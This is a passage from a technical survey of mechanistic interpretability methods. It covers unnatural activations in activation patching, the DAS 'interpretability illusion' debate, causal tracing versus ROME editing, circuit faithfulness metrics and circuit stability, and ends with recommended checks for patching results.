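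They compared the cloud of altered activations with a cloud of natural ones using earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must move to match the other. All three methods produced activations farther from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. None of the three methods copies a head's whole output from a matched prompt, so the results don't show how far ordinary activation patching moves activations from natural ones.

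An unnatural activation can be harmless. If the next layer depends only on the sum of two neurons, adding 3 to one and subtracting 3 from the other changes nothing downstream. Changing an activation's size also has no effect downstream if later layers use only its sign. But whether a change is harmless depends on the claim, and adding 3 and subtracting 3 would still invalidate a claim about how much each neuron contributes to the sum.

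The paper illustrates the harmful kind with a small network that adds up the outputs of three units. Each unit outputs 0 unless its input is positive, and a total above 0 means class A. Each class has two kinds of input. The patch takes an activation from class B, adds the average class A activation, and subtracts the average class B activation.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
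| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both kinds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second kind, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the network's output from class B to class A, as intended. But the first works only through unit 3, which is never active on a natural input. A researcher who looked only at the output would count the first patch's result as evidence about how the network recognises class A.

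Such a change can also go unnoticed if the patch is tested in only one context. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and an extra input from the context. At some values of that input, the first patched activation produces class C instead of class A, although those values would not produce class C with a natural activation.

One safeguard they suggest is to move a patched activation to the nearest weighted average of natural activations from the target class, though that average isn't necessarily a natural activation itself. In this network, both patched activations move to the average of the two class A activations, which gives a total of 0. This removes the false effect through unit 3, but it also removes the effect of the second patch, which used a unit that class A inputs use.

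The same objection applies to their main proposal, which trains DAS with an added penalty that grows with the distance between the patched activation and the average of natural activations that have the intended properties. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. On synthetic data, replacing the usual training objective with a version of the penalty cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Directions that produced smaller distances also worked better on classes they had not been trained on. Grant and colleagues state that smaller distances don't guarantee the absence of hidden pathways. The method also works only when researchers train the patch, so it can't help when they copy a head's output from one prompt to another.

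### Waking an inactive pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already described one harmful case in detail in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They studied patches along a single direction, which leave the rest of the activation alone. If $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction of length 1, $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation in the run being patched and $\mathbf{a}'$ is the activation in the other run, then

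$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{a} + \big(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}' - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}\big)\,\mathbf{v}$$

Their example is a network that copies its input through three hidden units. On input $x$, the units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third passes the input to the output. The table shows patches from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1.

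| Patched direction | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

For the last row, $\mathbf{v} = (1/\sqrt2,\, 1/\sqrt2,\, 0)$. The projections of the two runs onto $\mathbf{v}$ are $5/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $(4/\sqrt2)\,\mathbf{v} = (2, 2, 0)$. The difference between the runs comes entirely from the first unit, but the patch puts half of the change into the second, which has a weight of 2 in the output. The output is the same as it would be if the direction carried the signal.

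MLP layers have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first in an IOI sentence. They searched the MLP neurons of layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and separately the residual stream after that layer. They tested each direction on sentences with new names and templates, patching between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

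| What they patched | MLP neurons, layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

For the MLP, the disconnected part is the part that the layer's output weights map to zero. For the residual stream, it is the part that doesn't affect the name movers' queries, though it can still affect other components.

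The learned MLP direction appears to account for nearly half of the behaviour, but patching all the neurons slightly strengthens the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output also eliminates most of its effect. The residual stream direction has neither problem. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the trained layer stores the names' order.

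They acknowledge that the MLP could instead contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel, and that the patch could separate them by changing only one. They consider this less likely because every MLP layer between two communicating components should contain such a direction, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task. They recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, where earlier components can't bypass the patch at that position.

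### The reply and what survives

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, object to the word "illusion" and to the test that removes the disconnected part. They apply this test to the third unit of the three-unit network, which undoubtedly carries the signal. The unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect is left and the test would reject the right answer.

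That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, and the patch then gives 5 again. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the loss, but it removes it. However, the misleading direction also gives 5 when its remainder is rescaled. The network has only one output, so only one direction in the hidden units can affect it, and both remainders point that way. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small outputs 768 numbers, so the remainders of two directions there needn't point the same way, and the fall from 46.7% to 13.5% isn't due to scaling.

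Their second objection is that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. That standard is reasonable for a complete account of the task but too strict for one component, since three components that each removed 46.7% of the logit difference would reverse the answer. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also got about 4% for the MLP neurons, compared with 70% for the residual stream. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' order. The two groups therefore agree about the model but disagree about whether a 46.7% effect on the logit difference would mislead anyone.

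The objection is stronger for a further experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained only to turn "Paris" into "Rome" for one pair of prompts may not encode anything more general.

Wu and colleagues agree that the geometric pattern will be common in MLP layers, but call it a fact about representations rather than an illusion. Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the reply, later worked on the study by Grant and colleagues, which classifies changes along a dormant direction as a form of unnatural activation. The comparison with the whole activation and the search with random weights still support the conclusion that a learned direction can produce the intended output without being the route the model uses, because neither relies on the disputed test. The problem concerns patches along chosen or learned directions,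 since copying a head's or MLP layer's entire output can't mix a disconnected direction with a dormant one in this way.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used their causal tracing results to choose where to edit facts. Their editing method, ROME, makes a small change to the output weights of one MLP layer so that the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with a different city. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits to the layer it identifies should work best.

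*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. For each fact and layer, it compared the tracing effect with how much a ROME edit raised the probability of the new answer. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. In layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13).

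ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation to explain. But the finding also held for other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a known fact or strengthening it. In those cases, layer choice alone explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, which is almost the same setup as causal tracing.

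Work by Makelov and colleagues suggests why edits succeed in so many places. They showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention along one direction of the MLP's activations. The intervention almost completely stopped working when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. An edit can therefore create a new pathway through a layer, whether or not the layer held the original fact.

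So a successful edit doesn't confirm that a fact was stored in the edited layer, and a large tracing effect at a layer is a poor reason to edit there. Tracing may still be right about where the information is during a normal run. The study concludes that the two experiments answer different questions, and it credits tracing with identifying the last subject token as important, which is also the best token for ROME to target. Its main results used noise and windows of five layers, so a more precise method might still predict editing success better.

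### The same circuit with different scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) looked at seven well-known patching studies and found that no two used the same procedure. Wang and colleagues had used average values to score the IOI circuit at 87%. When Miller and colleagues varied that procedure, other defensible choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

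- Replacing individual connections raised the score compared with replacing whole components. With token positions specified, the median was well above 100%, although this version matches the claimed circuit most closely.
- Resampled values gave lower scores than averages.
- Ignoring the circuit's token positions, and so replacing the other components at every position, also lowered the score.
- Computing the average values from more prompts raised it.

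A circuit's score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. If the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 90%, while averaging the two percentages gives 112.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and Miller and colleagues obtained substantially higher scores with the second.

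A circuit's average score can also be near 100% when it matches the model poorly on individual prompts. The middle half of the IOI scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit reproduces the model's average behaviour much better than its behaviour on a given sentence.

Some of these differences arise because the replacement value partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a compiled transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its attention heads uses each token's position, which is the same in every prompt. The connection that supplies the position therefore seems unnecessary under resampling, which leaves that information intact, but essential under zeroing, which destroys it. This also explains why ACDC seemed to fail on compiled models when it used corrupted values,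 because its results were compared with the circuits that zeroing requires. When Miller and colleagues instead used the connections that resampling requires as the reference, ACDC and two other methods recovered them perfectly.

### Circuits that change with the prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much the results depend on the sample of prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the mean effect. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

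An average can still be reliable despite this variation. With a standard deviation of half the mean, the standard error over 100 prompts is only 5% of the mean. The variation is a bigger problem when choosing which connections to include in a circuit, because this requires a cut-off, and small changes in score can move connections near the cut-off in or out.

To measure how much a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it, Méloux and colleagues resampled the original prompts 100 times, with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each sample. They scored pairs of circuits by dividing the number of shared connections by the number that appear in either circuit. The average score was 0.561 across GPT-2 small, two Llama models with 1 billion parameters, and three tasks. Two circuits with 100 connections each would score about that if they shared 72. The average was 0.790 for freshly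 generated prompts and 0.799 for paraphrased ones. It's odd that fresh prompts gave more stable circuits than resampled ones, because the two should vary about equally for samples of the same size.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. On the year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one variant of EAP-IG returned a circuit that scored only 0.086 against the reference circuit for that task. The two circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared three. The lowest score on IOI was 0.071, for circuits of 9 and 6 connections that shared one. The IOI circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be. The year-task comparison is more worrying, because both of those circuits matched the model on about 80% of prompts.

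Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8 across 100 or more resamples. They also note that overlap counts all connections equally, so a changing circuit could still contain a stable core.

### Checks for a patching result

A confidence interval around each average effect shows whether there are enough prompts. Suppose a head has a mean effect of 0.2 logits and a standard deviation of 0.4. With 25 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.36, which is too wide to rank the head against most others. With 400 prompts, it runs from 0.16 to 0.24. The interval describes only the average, so it should be shown with a plot of the effects on individual prompts.

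Researchers should also choose components on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another. The heads that score highest in a sweep do so partly by chance, so their effects usually shrink on new prompts. The second set should contain new names and sentence templates, as in the tests by Makelov and colleagues, who found that DAS can overfit when its training prompts contain only a few names.

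Repeating the experiment with a second corruption shows how much a result depends on the prompt pair. For IOI, a researcher could use three unrelated names in one corruption and swap the two original names in the other. A head that matters under only one corruption may still be part of the mechanism, but the researcher should say which one. Averaging the two scores would hide the difference. Results can also depend on the replacement value, the metric and the token positions, so it's best to choose these before the experiment and then repeat it with one reasonable alternative to each.

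A patch along a learned direction needs further controls. The simplest is to patch the whole activation at the same place. If patching the direction has a large effect but patching the whole activation has none, that is a warning sign, although cancelling signals could also produce this result. Repeating the search for a direction in a layer with random weights shows how strong an effect the search can produce without any trained mechanism.

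For a circuit, the most useful check is to repeat the search on resampled prompts and report how often each connection appears. A connection found in 95 of 100 searches deserves more confidence than one found in 40, even if both are in the final diagram.
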